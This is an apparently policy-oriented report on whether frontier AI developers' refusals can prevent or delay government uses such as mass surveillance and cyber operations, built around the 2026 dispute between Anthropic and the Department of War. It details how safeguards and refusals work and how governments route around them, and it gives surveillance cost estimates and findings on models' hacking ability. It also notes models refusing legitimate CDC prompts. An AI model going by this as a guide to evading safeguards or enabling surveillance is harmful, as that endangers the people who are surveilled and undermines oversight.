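# How Concentrated the Frontier AI Market Must Be for a Company's Refusal to Constrain a Government

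## What a company's refusal can do to a government

Governments buy AI models from the few companies that build the most capable ones, and sometimes want to use them in ways the developer rejects. For example, a ministry might want to merge commercially available records of people's movements, web browsing and contacts into a profile of every resident. The company with the best model for the job might refuse, while three other companies sell models that are nearly as good. Whether the ministry gets its profiles then depends on how firmly the first company holds to its refusal, on what the other three can supply, how soon and on what terms, and on what the ministry can do to the company that refused.

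In February 2026, the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War) demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk, which shuts a supplier out of sensitive military systems. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, lists the appellate case as ongoing in November 2026.

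### Frontier models and the limits on their use

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a frontier developer is a company or institute whose best models are at that level. Last year's frontier model may now be well behind the newest frontier models but still be good enough for a particular job.

The models in question are mostly large language models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes these as systems that learn patterns in language from massive datasets and produce responses resembling a person's. With access to other software, they can also carry out tasks without continuous direction. Because they are general-purpose, the same model can summarize foreign intelligence reports and sort through a citizen's browsing history. A developer therefore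 usually can't prevent a use by declining to build a product for it, and has to put limits on the existing product instead.

The court's order describes three layers of limits on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene, and has a usage policy that lists applications customers agree to avoid. Large customers can negotiate their own versions of the policy. The version for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers face, but it kept the two prohibitions that later led to the dispute. The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the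 department used the model.

A contractual limit works only as far as the buyer honors it or fears the consequences of breaking it, but limits that the developer trains into a model stay with it wherever it is used. The D.C. Circuit gave these trained limits a lot of weight when it upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noting that they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one such case in 2025, according to the California order, the commercial version of Claude declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

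A developer can also take a middle course by keeping the model on servers where it can monitor use and intervene. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company supplies the department only through the cloud and runs its own safety software there. That software includes classifiers (programs that sort requests by type), which let the company check whether anyone has crossed its stated red lines.

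The department has been interested in how the models behave as well as in the contracts. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported on a contract document that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that it had rejected the phrase and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the final version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. It remains unclear what the parties signed, but even by OpenAI's account, the department proposed the wording.

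Here, a refusal is a developer's decision not to supply a government at all, or to supply it only with restrictions, which are limits on use that the developer makes a condition of supply. Engineers also use "refusal" for a model turning down a prompt, but the word does not have that meaning here.

### What "any lawful use" means

An "any lawful use" term lets a government use a model for whatever the law permits, without further limits from the vendor. In a January 9 memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put this language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

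The "any lawful use" term doesn't permit the Department of War to break the law, but it does permit legal uses that the developer would forbid. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), gave an example in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. US law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble these records into a picture of any person's life, automatically and for very large numbers of people. The department could ask for that under "any lawful use", but not under Anthropic's restriction on mass domestic surveillance.

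The term also settles who decides what is lawful. Tillipman (2026), a scholar of procurement law, points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the government interprets the law at the moment of use, while a contractor who disagrees must go through a disputes process that may take months or years. Tillipman has the same worry about OpenAI's agreement, which permits "all lawful purposes" and defines its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely by reference to existing law and department policy. On that reading, the contract language adds little to the government's existing obligations, and any real restriction comes mostly from the software OpenAI runs itself.

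Some parts of a government push harder than others to use AI without vendor restrictions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much civilian procurement, proposed a contract clause that would have given the government an irrevocable license for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred AI systems from withholding outputs because of a vendor's own policies. Industry objected. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the June version dropped both provisions.

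### Refusing outright and refusing in part

Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude to the government with the two restrictions in place, and Amodei wrote that this was the company's "strong preference". The offer was milder than an outright refusal, in which a developer sells the government nothing.

If a government accepts a developer's outright refusal and finds no replacement, it loses everything the model could have done for it, including work the developer had no objection to. A restriction is easier to live with because the government loses only the restricted use. It is also easier to get around, because the government can keep the developer's model for most of its work and buy a second model for the restricted use.

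Some on the government's side nevertheless find restrictions more objectionable than outright refusals. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticize the government and "decline its business". Thayer objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor whose product the military depends on keeps control over lawful military uses. The D.C. Circuit shared this concern, citing a dispute over whether Anthropic's prohibitions covered an ongoing operation overseas. That dispute is weak evidence for the concern, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before the government acted, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, a buyer can reasonably worry about future disputes, so a government that accepts a restriction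 loses the value of the forgone use and also takes on some uncertainty about what the restriction covers.

### When a refusal counts as a constraint

A refusal can have three results. It can prevent the use, either permanently or until it is no longer worth doing. It can delay the use until a willing developer has a good enough model. Or it can leave the government to go ahead more or less on schedule, but with a weaker model, extra staff or the expense of rebuilding its systems around another vendor.

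In this report, a refusal constrains a government if it prevents or delays what the government plans to do. A delay counts only for as long as it lasts, so a claim that a refusal causes delay needs to state how many months. Higher cost alone does not count. If the ministry in the opening example pays a fifth more and still builds its profiles, the refusal has not helped the residents. If the higher cost makes the ministry drop the plan, the refusal counts as prevention.

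How much a delay matters depends on the use. A six-month delay is as good as prevention if the ministry wants its profiles before an election four months away, but it will hardly matter in ten years if the ministry is building a permanent system. Delay also hurts some buyers more than others. Hegseth's memorandum calls for the latest models to reach the department's users within 30 days of public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. If the department is serious about this, a lag of a few months will hurt it more than it would most agencies.

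### Accept, switch or coerce

An ordinary customer who dislikes a vendor's terms can take them or go elsewhere. A government can do both of these things, and it is also the sovereign: it makes and enforces the law under which the vendor operates. Even within a contract, Tillipman writes, the government is "not an ordinary counterparty". It can end an agreement for its own convenience and direct changes to the work. Under the standard federal rules, a contractor in a dispute typically has to keep performing and seek relief later, usually in money. (Many AI deals may fall outside those rules, in which case the protections on both sides are whatever the parties negotiated.)

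A government facing a refusal has three options. It can accept the refusal, and either work within the developer's restriction or, if the refusal is outright, go without the AI for that use. It can switch to a developer that will supply what it wants. Or it can use its legal and political powers to coerce the refusing developer into complying.

Hegseth raised the second and third of these in a single meeting with Anthropic on February 24. According to the undisputed account in the California order, he said the department "had many other vendors to choose from". He then threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Amodei called these threats contradictory, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product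 as essential. They do contradict each other as descriptions of Anthropic, but they make more sense as negotiating moves, because excluding a supplier is practical when the government can replace it, and compulsion is available when it can't.

It isn't always clear whether a government is switching vendors or coercing one. A department that drops a vendor and buys from a competitor is switching, and the California court, which ruled against the government on most of the case, treated the department's right to choose its own AI vendor as undisputed. But Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. That goes well beyond choosing a vendor. It makes refusing more damaging for Anthropic and riskier for other developers, so it counts as coercion.

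Switching suppliers also causes disruption, which a government can work to reduce in advance. Hegseth's memorandum directs program managers to build AI systems from parts that another company can replace at commercial speed. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements to put other companies' technology on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, while the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) lists eight: SpaceX (which now includes the AI developer xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Several of these are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models, so the list overstates how many replacements for Claude the department had. At the end of August, xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots joined Google's on the portal through which the department's staff use AI, as Vincent (2026) reported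 in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* had argued in February that what Anthropic refused mattered less than what the other companies seemed willing to accept.

A company's refusal therefore holds only when accepting it would burden the government less than either of its other two responses, counting money, lost time, weaker performance, legal risk and political damage.

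Suppose the ministry rates how bad each option would be for it, with giving up the profiles at 100, coercing the company at 60 and switching to another company at 30. The ministry switches. If the three other companies did not exist, switching would mean waiting years for a new developer, and its rating would rise to 150. The refusal would still fail, because the ministry would rather coerce the company than give up the profiles. It would give way only if courts, legislators or public opinion pushed the rating for coercion above 100. A concentrated market therefore stops the government from switching but not from coercing the company. The more the government wants the use, the worse both options have to be before it gives way.

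An analyst judging a real case first names the use and its capability bar, the lowest level of model performance at which the use works. The analyst then counts the developers whose models clear that bar, estimates how many months the others need to catch up, and finds out which of them are willing to supply the government on its terms. If the willing developers together lack the capacity to meet the government's demand, the refusing developer is pivotal. The last step is to estimate what the government would lose by switching suppliers, by accepting the refusal, and by coercing the developer, and to see which loss is smallest. The loss from switching also shows how much bargaining power the developer has.

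## Counting the developers that could do the job

An analyst can count the developers able to do a job in five steps:

1. Name the use, in enough detail that someone could test a model on it. "Surveillance" is too vague. "Merge purchased records of movements, browsing and contacts into a profile of each of ten million residents" will do.
2. Set the capability bar for that use.
3. Fix a date, because the answer can change within weeks.
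4. Drop every developer that the government can't or won't buy from.
5. Count the remaining developers that have at least one model over the bar.

The analyst counts developers rather than models, because a company that objects to a use will normally withhold all its models for that use. When Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, launched the current version of its Intelligence Index on October 27, the top five models came from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The count includes the company that refuses, so if the count is three, the government has two possible replacements, and fewer if either of them also refuses.

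### Setting the bar

The surest way to set the capability threshold is to test models on the work itself. The research group Epoch AI did this for a kind of hacking that an intelligence agency might want. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and in the meantime an attacker can study the fix, find the flaw it repairs and exploit it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, built working attacks of this kind on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. The researchers couldn't get the same result against Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better prompting might.

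GLM-5.3 is therefore capable enough to attack Firefox this way, even though it scores 32 on the Intelligence Index to the leader's 65. An analyst who assumed that only a frontier model could break into a major browser would have counted two or three developers and missed several others.

The ministry's profiles may not need a frontier model either. Much of the work is matching names across databases and summarizing the results, and the ministry may accept mistakes that a hospital or a bank would not. The more errors a government will accept, the more developers have a model good enough for the job.

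### The count at three bars

Often nobody outside the government can run such a test, so the analyst has to use a general index. The Intelligence Index averages nine tests, with equal weight on knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Meta's Muse Wonder had 44, and its cheaper Muse Ember had 36. The best Chinese scores, from the October launch, were 46 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 32 each for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

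| Capability bar | Developers with a public model at or above it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Low (30) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai | 7 |
| Middle (40) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot AI, Meta | 5 |
| High (60) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |

Near the top scores, moving the bar by a point or two changes the count. Two developers clear a bar of 61, and one clears a bar of 63. The date matters just as much. On October 27 the best score was 58, so no developer cleared the high bar, but three weeks later three did.

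The table omits Elon Musk's xAI because its score comes from an older version of the index and isn't comparable. Its Grok 4.6 scored 61 on that version in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). That put it two points behind the leader and just ahead of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46 on the current version, xAI probably clears the middle bar. It probably misses the high bar. Including xAI would raise the count to six at the middle bar and eight at the low bar.

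Changing the tests can also change the count, even when the models stay the same. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found xAI, Moonshot, Meta and Z.ai all within single digits of first place. The best open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) trailed the leader by 3 points on the previous version of the index and by 12 on the new one. A cutoff of five points behind the leader would therefore have included the best open-weight developer before the October revision and excluded it afterwards. It is safer to count developers whose models meet the job's requirements than those whose models score close to the best one.

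### Turning points into months

A five-point gap means little to a government until someone expresses it as time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale, suits this better, because Epoch AI has estimated how fast the best score on it rises: about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with a score of 174. The previous record, which Bogaart and colleagues give as 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The gap in months is the gap in points divided by the yearly rate, times twelve:

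12 × (174 − 169) / 14 ≈ 4.3 months

On that estimate, OpenAI would have caught up in March 2027, but it took about eight days. By November 17 OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Epoch AI found it roughly tied with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names them as the top two models on the ECI.

The formula gives the time the best score usually takes to rise by five points. That measures the size of the gap fairly well but is a poor forecast of when a particular rival will close it. OpenAI was already working on its new model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2, and developers tend to improve in jumps. Google scored 157 in early September with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 166 in mid-October with Gemini 4 Argon, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That nine-point gain would take nearly eight months at the trend rate, though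 part of it may come from comparing one of Google's lighter models with a heavier one. If Anthropic had refused a government something on November 9 and counted on four months of leverage over it, the leverage might have lasted about a week.

On Epoch AI's scale, a one-point lead could easily be noise, but a three-point lead is almost certainly real. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, although both scored 169 in October, and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 166.

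The rate of 14 points a year applies only to the ECI. In October, Gemini 4 Argon trailed the leaders by 3 points on the ECI and by 8 on the Intelligence Index. Applying the same rate to both would put the model under three months behind on the ECI and almost seven months behind on the Intelligence Index.

### Differences between tasks

An index averages results across tests, but a government buys a model for particular work. Five developers each led at least one of the nine tests that Artificial Analysis used in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one test of work in a computer terminal, with 67%, but scored 34% on a similar test built from scientific research, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Meta's Muse Wonder Full led on reasoning from professional documents. The best supplier for a ministry that mainly wanted a model to read files might therefore be well down the general ranking.

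This affects the capability margin, which is how much better the refusing developer's model is for the government's use than the best model from a willing developer. If Anthropic refuses and OpenAI is willing, the margin is three points on the Intelligence Index and about zero on the ECI. The margin is negative on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Fable 5.2. If the government's work resembled those tasks, it would lose no capability by switching.

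Google's position changes even more. Gemini 4 Carbon is only five points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, but its 10.9% on GDPx is little more than half of Astra's score. The realistic count for the hardest work may therefore be two developers rather than three. Even GDPx is only a rough guide, because by design it excludes government work and covers fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity.

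Where a test exists for the specific use, it should replace the general index. For example, Mantell and Stewart put Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at 171 and GLM-5.3 at 160 on the cybersecurity version of the ECI, but warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

### A model's best and its usual performance

A high benchmark score does not mean that a model can do a job dependably. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports how six leading models did on 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Each model had one attempt at each task and about the context a new employee would get. The top two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the marks. The paper argues that benchmarks overstate what models can do at work because benchmark makers often compare models with earlier models rather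 than with people and favor tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for the test. When Epoch AI repeated the exercise with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, neither met the standard it expects of an employee.

The count can be much smaller if the use requires a model to work unsupervised for hours. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test of 18 models in simulated nine-hour workdays with changing duties and rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 models stayed below 20%. If the use requires a model to complete at least half its days, two developers qualify. If it requires nine days out of ten, none do, and the government will have to wait or add staff whether or not any company refuses.

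Before counting a developer, the analyst should also check that its model clears the bar at a price the government would pay, because the headline scores come from models running at their most expensive settings. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest effort setting, at $10.04 per task, and 35 at its lowest, at $0.98. If each of the ministry's ten million profiles cost as much as one task, a single pass would cost about $100 million at the highest setting and $10 million at the lowest, where the model would miss the middle bar. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task, so a pass would cost about $13 million.

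### Models that are not on public sale

The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they sometimes let outsiders use them. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reports that a research system from the organization PSI used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a conjecture from 2008.

Developers also keep less-safeguarded versions of their public models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, used the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic did the same with version 5.2, offering Fable to the public and the unguarded Mythos only to vetted groups.

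Public tests measure models with their safeguards on. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that Fable 5 fell back on an older model for roughly 8% of the Intelligence Index's tasks, and that nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5. Kan and colleagues likewise find that safety classifiers lower the GDPx scores of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, came first in biology, which they attribute to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refusing more of the tasks. A government that can negotiate for versions with fewer safeguards, as the Pentagon did with Claude, would be choosing among models that rank differently.

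Estimates based on public scores leave out unreleased models. They understate what the government gives up if the refusing company has a far better model in reserve, and overstate it if a rival is about to release a new model, as OpenAI's quick reply to Fable 5.2 illustrates. Governments may know more about unreleased models than outside analysts do, since developers often show new models to selected partners first. Google gave partners Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, two weeks before its public release.

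An outside analyst can account for unreleased models by counting twice, first with public models only and then assuming that each developer has a model several months ahead of its public one. The second count will usually add little at the low and middle bars, because the companies with the strongest unreleased models already clear those bars with their public models. It could add a developer such as Meta or xAI at the high bar, so the analyst should give a range there.

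### The pool for the United States, an ally and China

The fourth step drops the developers that a government can't or won't buy from, so its results differ between states. The table below assumes that the United States buys only American models, China buys only Chinese ones, and the ally will use both.

| Government | Low bar (30) | Middle bar (40) | High bar (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4 | 4 | 3 |
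| Ally with access to American models | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| The same ally without that access | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Lowering the bar from 40 to 30 adds no developers for the United States, because the extra ones are all Chinese. The four U.S. developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and xAI would probably be a fifth at the low and middle bars. Fewer are available for classified work, because the Pentagon's May agreements for its classified networks covered OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner SpaceX, but not Meta. If Anthropic refuses a classified use with a high bar, only OpenAI and Google remain.

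An ally such as Britain or Australia can have more developers to choose from than Washington and still be in a weaker position. Every developer in the count is American or Chinese. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.) The ally's access to the best models therefore depends on foreign companies and on the US government, which could restrict exports. If it lost that access, it could turn to Chinese open-weight models, whose developers can't take back a downloaded copy, but it would also need the computers to run them. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined.

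No Chinese company clears the high bar, so none could hold back a use that demanding by refusing to supply it. Only Moonshot appears to clear the middle bar, but that is probably an undercount, since Alibaba has no score in the table. In August, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max narrowly beat Grok 4.6 on a test of banking tasks and was statistically level with Claude Fable 5 on a test of professional work. Three Chinese developers clear the low bar, and two of them, DeepSeek and Z.ai, have already released the weights of the models that clear it. Neither could now stop the Chinese government, or any other government with enough computers, from using those models.

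## How long a lead lasts before others can supply the same use

A count of capable developers can go out of date within days. On December 1, 2026, two weeks after the mid-November scores in the last section, Amazon published the weights of a model called Ergo. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it level with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Ergo probably clears the low bar, and perhaps the middle one, so the United States has gained a domestic supplier. Amazon would also find it hard to refuse later, because an agency that has downloaded the weights can run them without the company's help. (A license could forbid some uses, but that would be another purely contractual limit.)

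A developer that refuses can count on its lead only for a while. The lag, L, is the number of months until a willing developer can do what the refusing developer can do now. How much L matters depends on whether the use gets harder as AI improves.

### Fixed and rising bars

Some uses require a fixed level of capability. Sorting bulk records or spotting a particular car in camera footage will be about as hard next year as it is today. Once a willing supplier has a model that can do the job, another developer's refusal no longer prevents the use, no matter how much better that developer's models become.

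Many surveillance uses are of this kind, and existing technology is already good enough for some of them. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) argues that mass surveillance technology is already in widespread use. He describes how federal agencies could use legally purchased datasets to match anonymous social media accounts to real names.

For other uses, the capability a model needs rises as the frontier advances, usually because an opponent has AI too. Cyber operations are the clearest case. If AI helps Firefox's maker deliver fixes to users sooner, an attacker will need a faster or more capable model to repeat the attacks described in the last section (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*).

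The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as preparation time for defenders. While only closed models have a new hacking ability, defenders with access to those models can use them to find and repair weaknesses. A government that gets the ability seven months late may be attacking networks that defenders have spent seven months repairing with those models.

The same system can be used for tasks of fixed difficulty, such as counting the cars on a road, and for tasks that get harder over time. A person who is trying to avoid recognition, for example, becomes harder to find as they learn what the system can do.

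### Measuring the lag

A company's refusal stops constraining a government, at the latest, once an open-weight model can do the same job, if the government has the computers and staff to run it. A willing closed developer may catch up much sooner, as OpenAI did with Fable 5.2 in about eight days. Governments could try to restrict open weights, but the US government debated a ban in 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

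Raschka measures the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. A government willing to run Chinese models can therefore expect a shorter wait than the US government, which probably won't run them.

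Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, but the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model shortens it. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks the same kind of gap, gives 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026.

The lag also depends on the task. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Lee and Barry work with Epoch AI, whose general index showed a shorter lag, averaging four months, between January and May (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*).

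Government testers found the opposite order for GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, which lagged less in hacking than in overall capability. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model, released in June, matched a closed model from six months earlier in overall capability and one from four months earlier in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also gives a four-month lag on narrow hacking tasks, but almost seven months on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

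The timing of the tests may explain part of the disagreement. Two closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, and AISI warned that its results did not show whether open models would make similar jumps. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Kimi K3, which was only 95 days behind at launch on Raschka's general measure. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% in the assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. An analyst who relied on the general lag would have badly underestimated how long a refusal could delay a hacking operation.

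It isn't clear whether the lag will shrink or grow. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of task each can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones, so open models would catch up in under a year if both rates continued. In March, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, and Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argued in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* that the lag would grow because the American companies' advantages in computing power, data and talent would compound. The three-month lag in December doesn't show this growth, but a larger lead held by the companies' unreleased models wouldn't show up in public scores. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants developers to release each new model to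 the public at least 90 days before using it to build the next, which would limit how far a private lead could grow.

Precise forecasts from these trends deserve little trust. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted the date in its title, but on that date Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. These studies measure how long ago closed models had the ability that open models have now, whereas L is how long willing suppliers will take to match today's best model. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at a steady pace.

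### Falling costs and the camera calculation

A government also has to be able to afford the use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

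Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, showed what falling costs could mean for surveillance in a March 2026 essay. Patel estimated the cost of having a model look at one frame every ten seconds from each of 100 million cameras. The estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per frame (tokens are the small pieces into which a model divides its input) and a price of $0.10 per million tokens:

- Each camera supplies 86,400 / 10 = 8,640 frames a day.
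- All the cameras together supply 864 billion frames a day, or 864 trillion tokens.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, that costs $86.4 million a day.
- Over 365 days, it comes to about $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

The cost is proportional to each of these assumptions. Looking at one frame a minute would cut it to about $5 billion, and skipping frames in which nothing moved would cut it further. The estimate covers only the cost of the model, not of collecting the video or acting on the results.

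Patel used a tenfold yearly fall in price. The table compares this with Epoch AI's average of 13-fold and with the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye find two years after a model first reaches a given performance level. They find that the cost of that performance falls much faster at first, by 75-fold a year. Recognizing objects in a camera frame is an old ability that is already cheap, so the 4.7-fold rate may be the best guide.

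| Date | 4.7-fold yearly fall | 10-fold yearly fall | 13-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion | $31.5 billion |
| March 2027 | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| March 2028 | $1.4 billion | $315 million | $187 million |
| March 2029 | $304 million | $32 million | $14 million |

If a government has a fixed yearly budget for the system, the wait until it can afford it is:

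months = 12 × ln(current yearly cost / budget) / ln(yearly fall)

With a budget of $1 billion, the wait from March 2026 is 16 months at the 13-fold rate, 18 months at the tenfold rate and 27 months at the 4.7-fold rate. Even at the slowest rate, the system would be within that budget by the middle of 2028.

These dates are uncertain. According to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), the benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover math, science and games of skill, so they may be a poor guide to the price of using AI to watch video. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr added that investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. A government running an open model on its own computers would not get that subsidy.

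### Whether refusal only postpones a use

According to Web Directions' *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel argues in the essay that advanced capabilities will spread quickly, partly through open models, even if the leading developers draw red lines. On this view, a refusal by Anthropic, or even by all the leading developers, only delays mass surveillance.

The leading developers' refusal may not delay camera surveillance at all. In AISI's hacking tests, a run of 100 million tokens on Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85. At that rate, the camera system would cost about $268 billion a year, so a government would choose a cheaper model whether or not Anthropic was willing to sell it Claude.

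A government that has downloaded a model's weights still needs computers to run it. To run Patel's full system soon, with its 864 trillion tokens a day, it would have to buy or commandeer a great deal of computing power, which takes time and is hard to do quietly. More efficient models would reduce the computing power needed, as would starting with the cameras in one city.

The need for integration work and skilled staff also slows a government down. Lambert says a model's weights matter much less than they appear to, because turning them into a system like Claude also takes software tools and expertise. Lambert roughly estimates that the hardware would be eighty servers costing a total of $100,000 a day, or about $37 million a year. A national defense ministry could easily afford that, but most police departments couldn't.

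An open model may also do worse at real work than its scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, that open models are four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, which are harder to train for. Dean Ball likewise thinks American coding agents are much further ahead than benchmarks show. But he suspects that a lot of everyday AI use resembles web search, where models have less room to improve.

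This helps a refusal most when the work is long and varied, and much less when the work is bulk surveillance, in which a model repeats simple steps millions of times. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert expects open models to take a growing share of this kind of repetitive automation. Patel's conclusion is therefore strongest for uses that require only a fixed level of capability, and weaker for operations against a capable opponent.

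Even a short delay can matter if it outlasts a political moment, such as a wave of protests whose organizers the government wants to identify. But the government will have the system ready for the next wave. To protect people permanently, someone has to use the delay to pass a law or win a court case, which can take longer than the delay lasts. Anthropic's dispute with the government was still in the courts after nine months.

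### Estimating L

L should include only the delay that the refusal causes. If a government has to wait two years until it can afford its cameras, and would have had to wait just as long with the refusing developer's help, the refusal has added nothing. This gives a simple formula:

L = months until the use works without the refusing developer − months until it would have worked with that developer

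An analyst can estimate the two terms as follows:

1. Check whether a willing supplier, or an open-weight model the government is prepared to run, already clears the capability bar. If so, the catch-up time is zero.
2. If not, take the range of lags from the test closest to the intended use, and subtract the months since a public model first cleared the bar.
3. Work out when the government could afford the use with each supplier. If that is later than the catch-up date, use the later date.
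4. Add the months needed for integration and for getting enough computing power. The money spent on this belongs in S, the one-off cost of switching.

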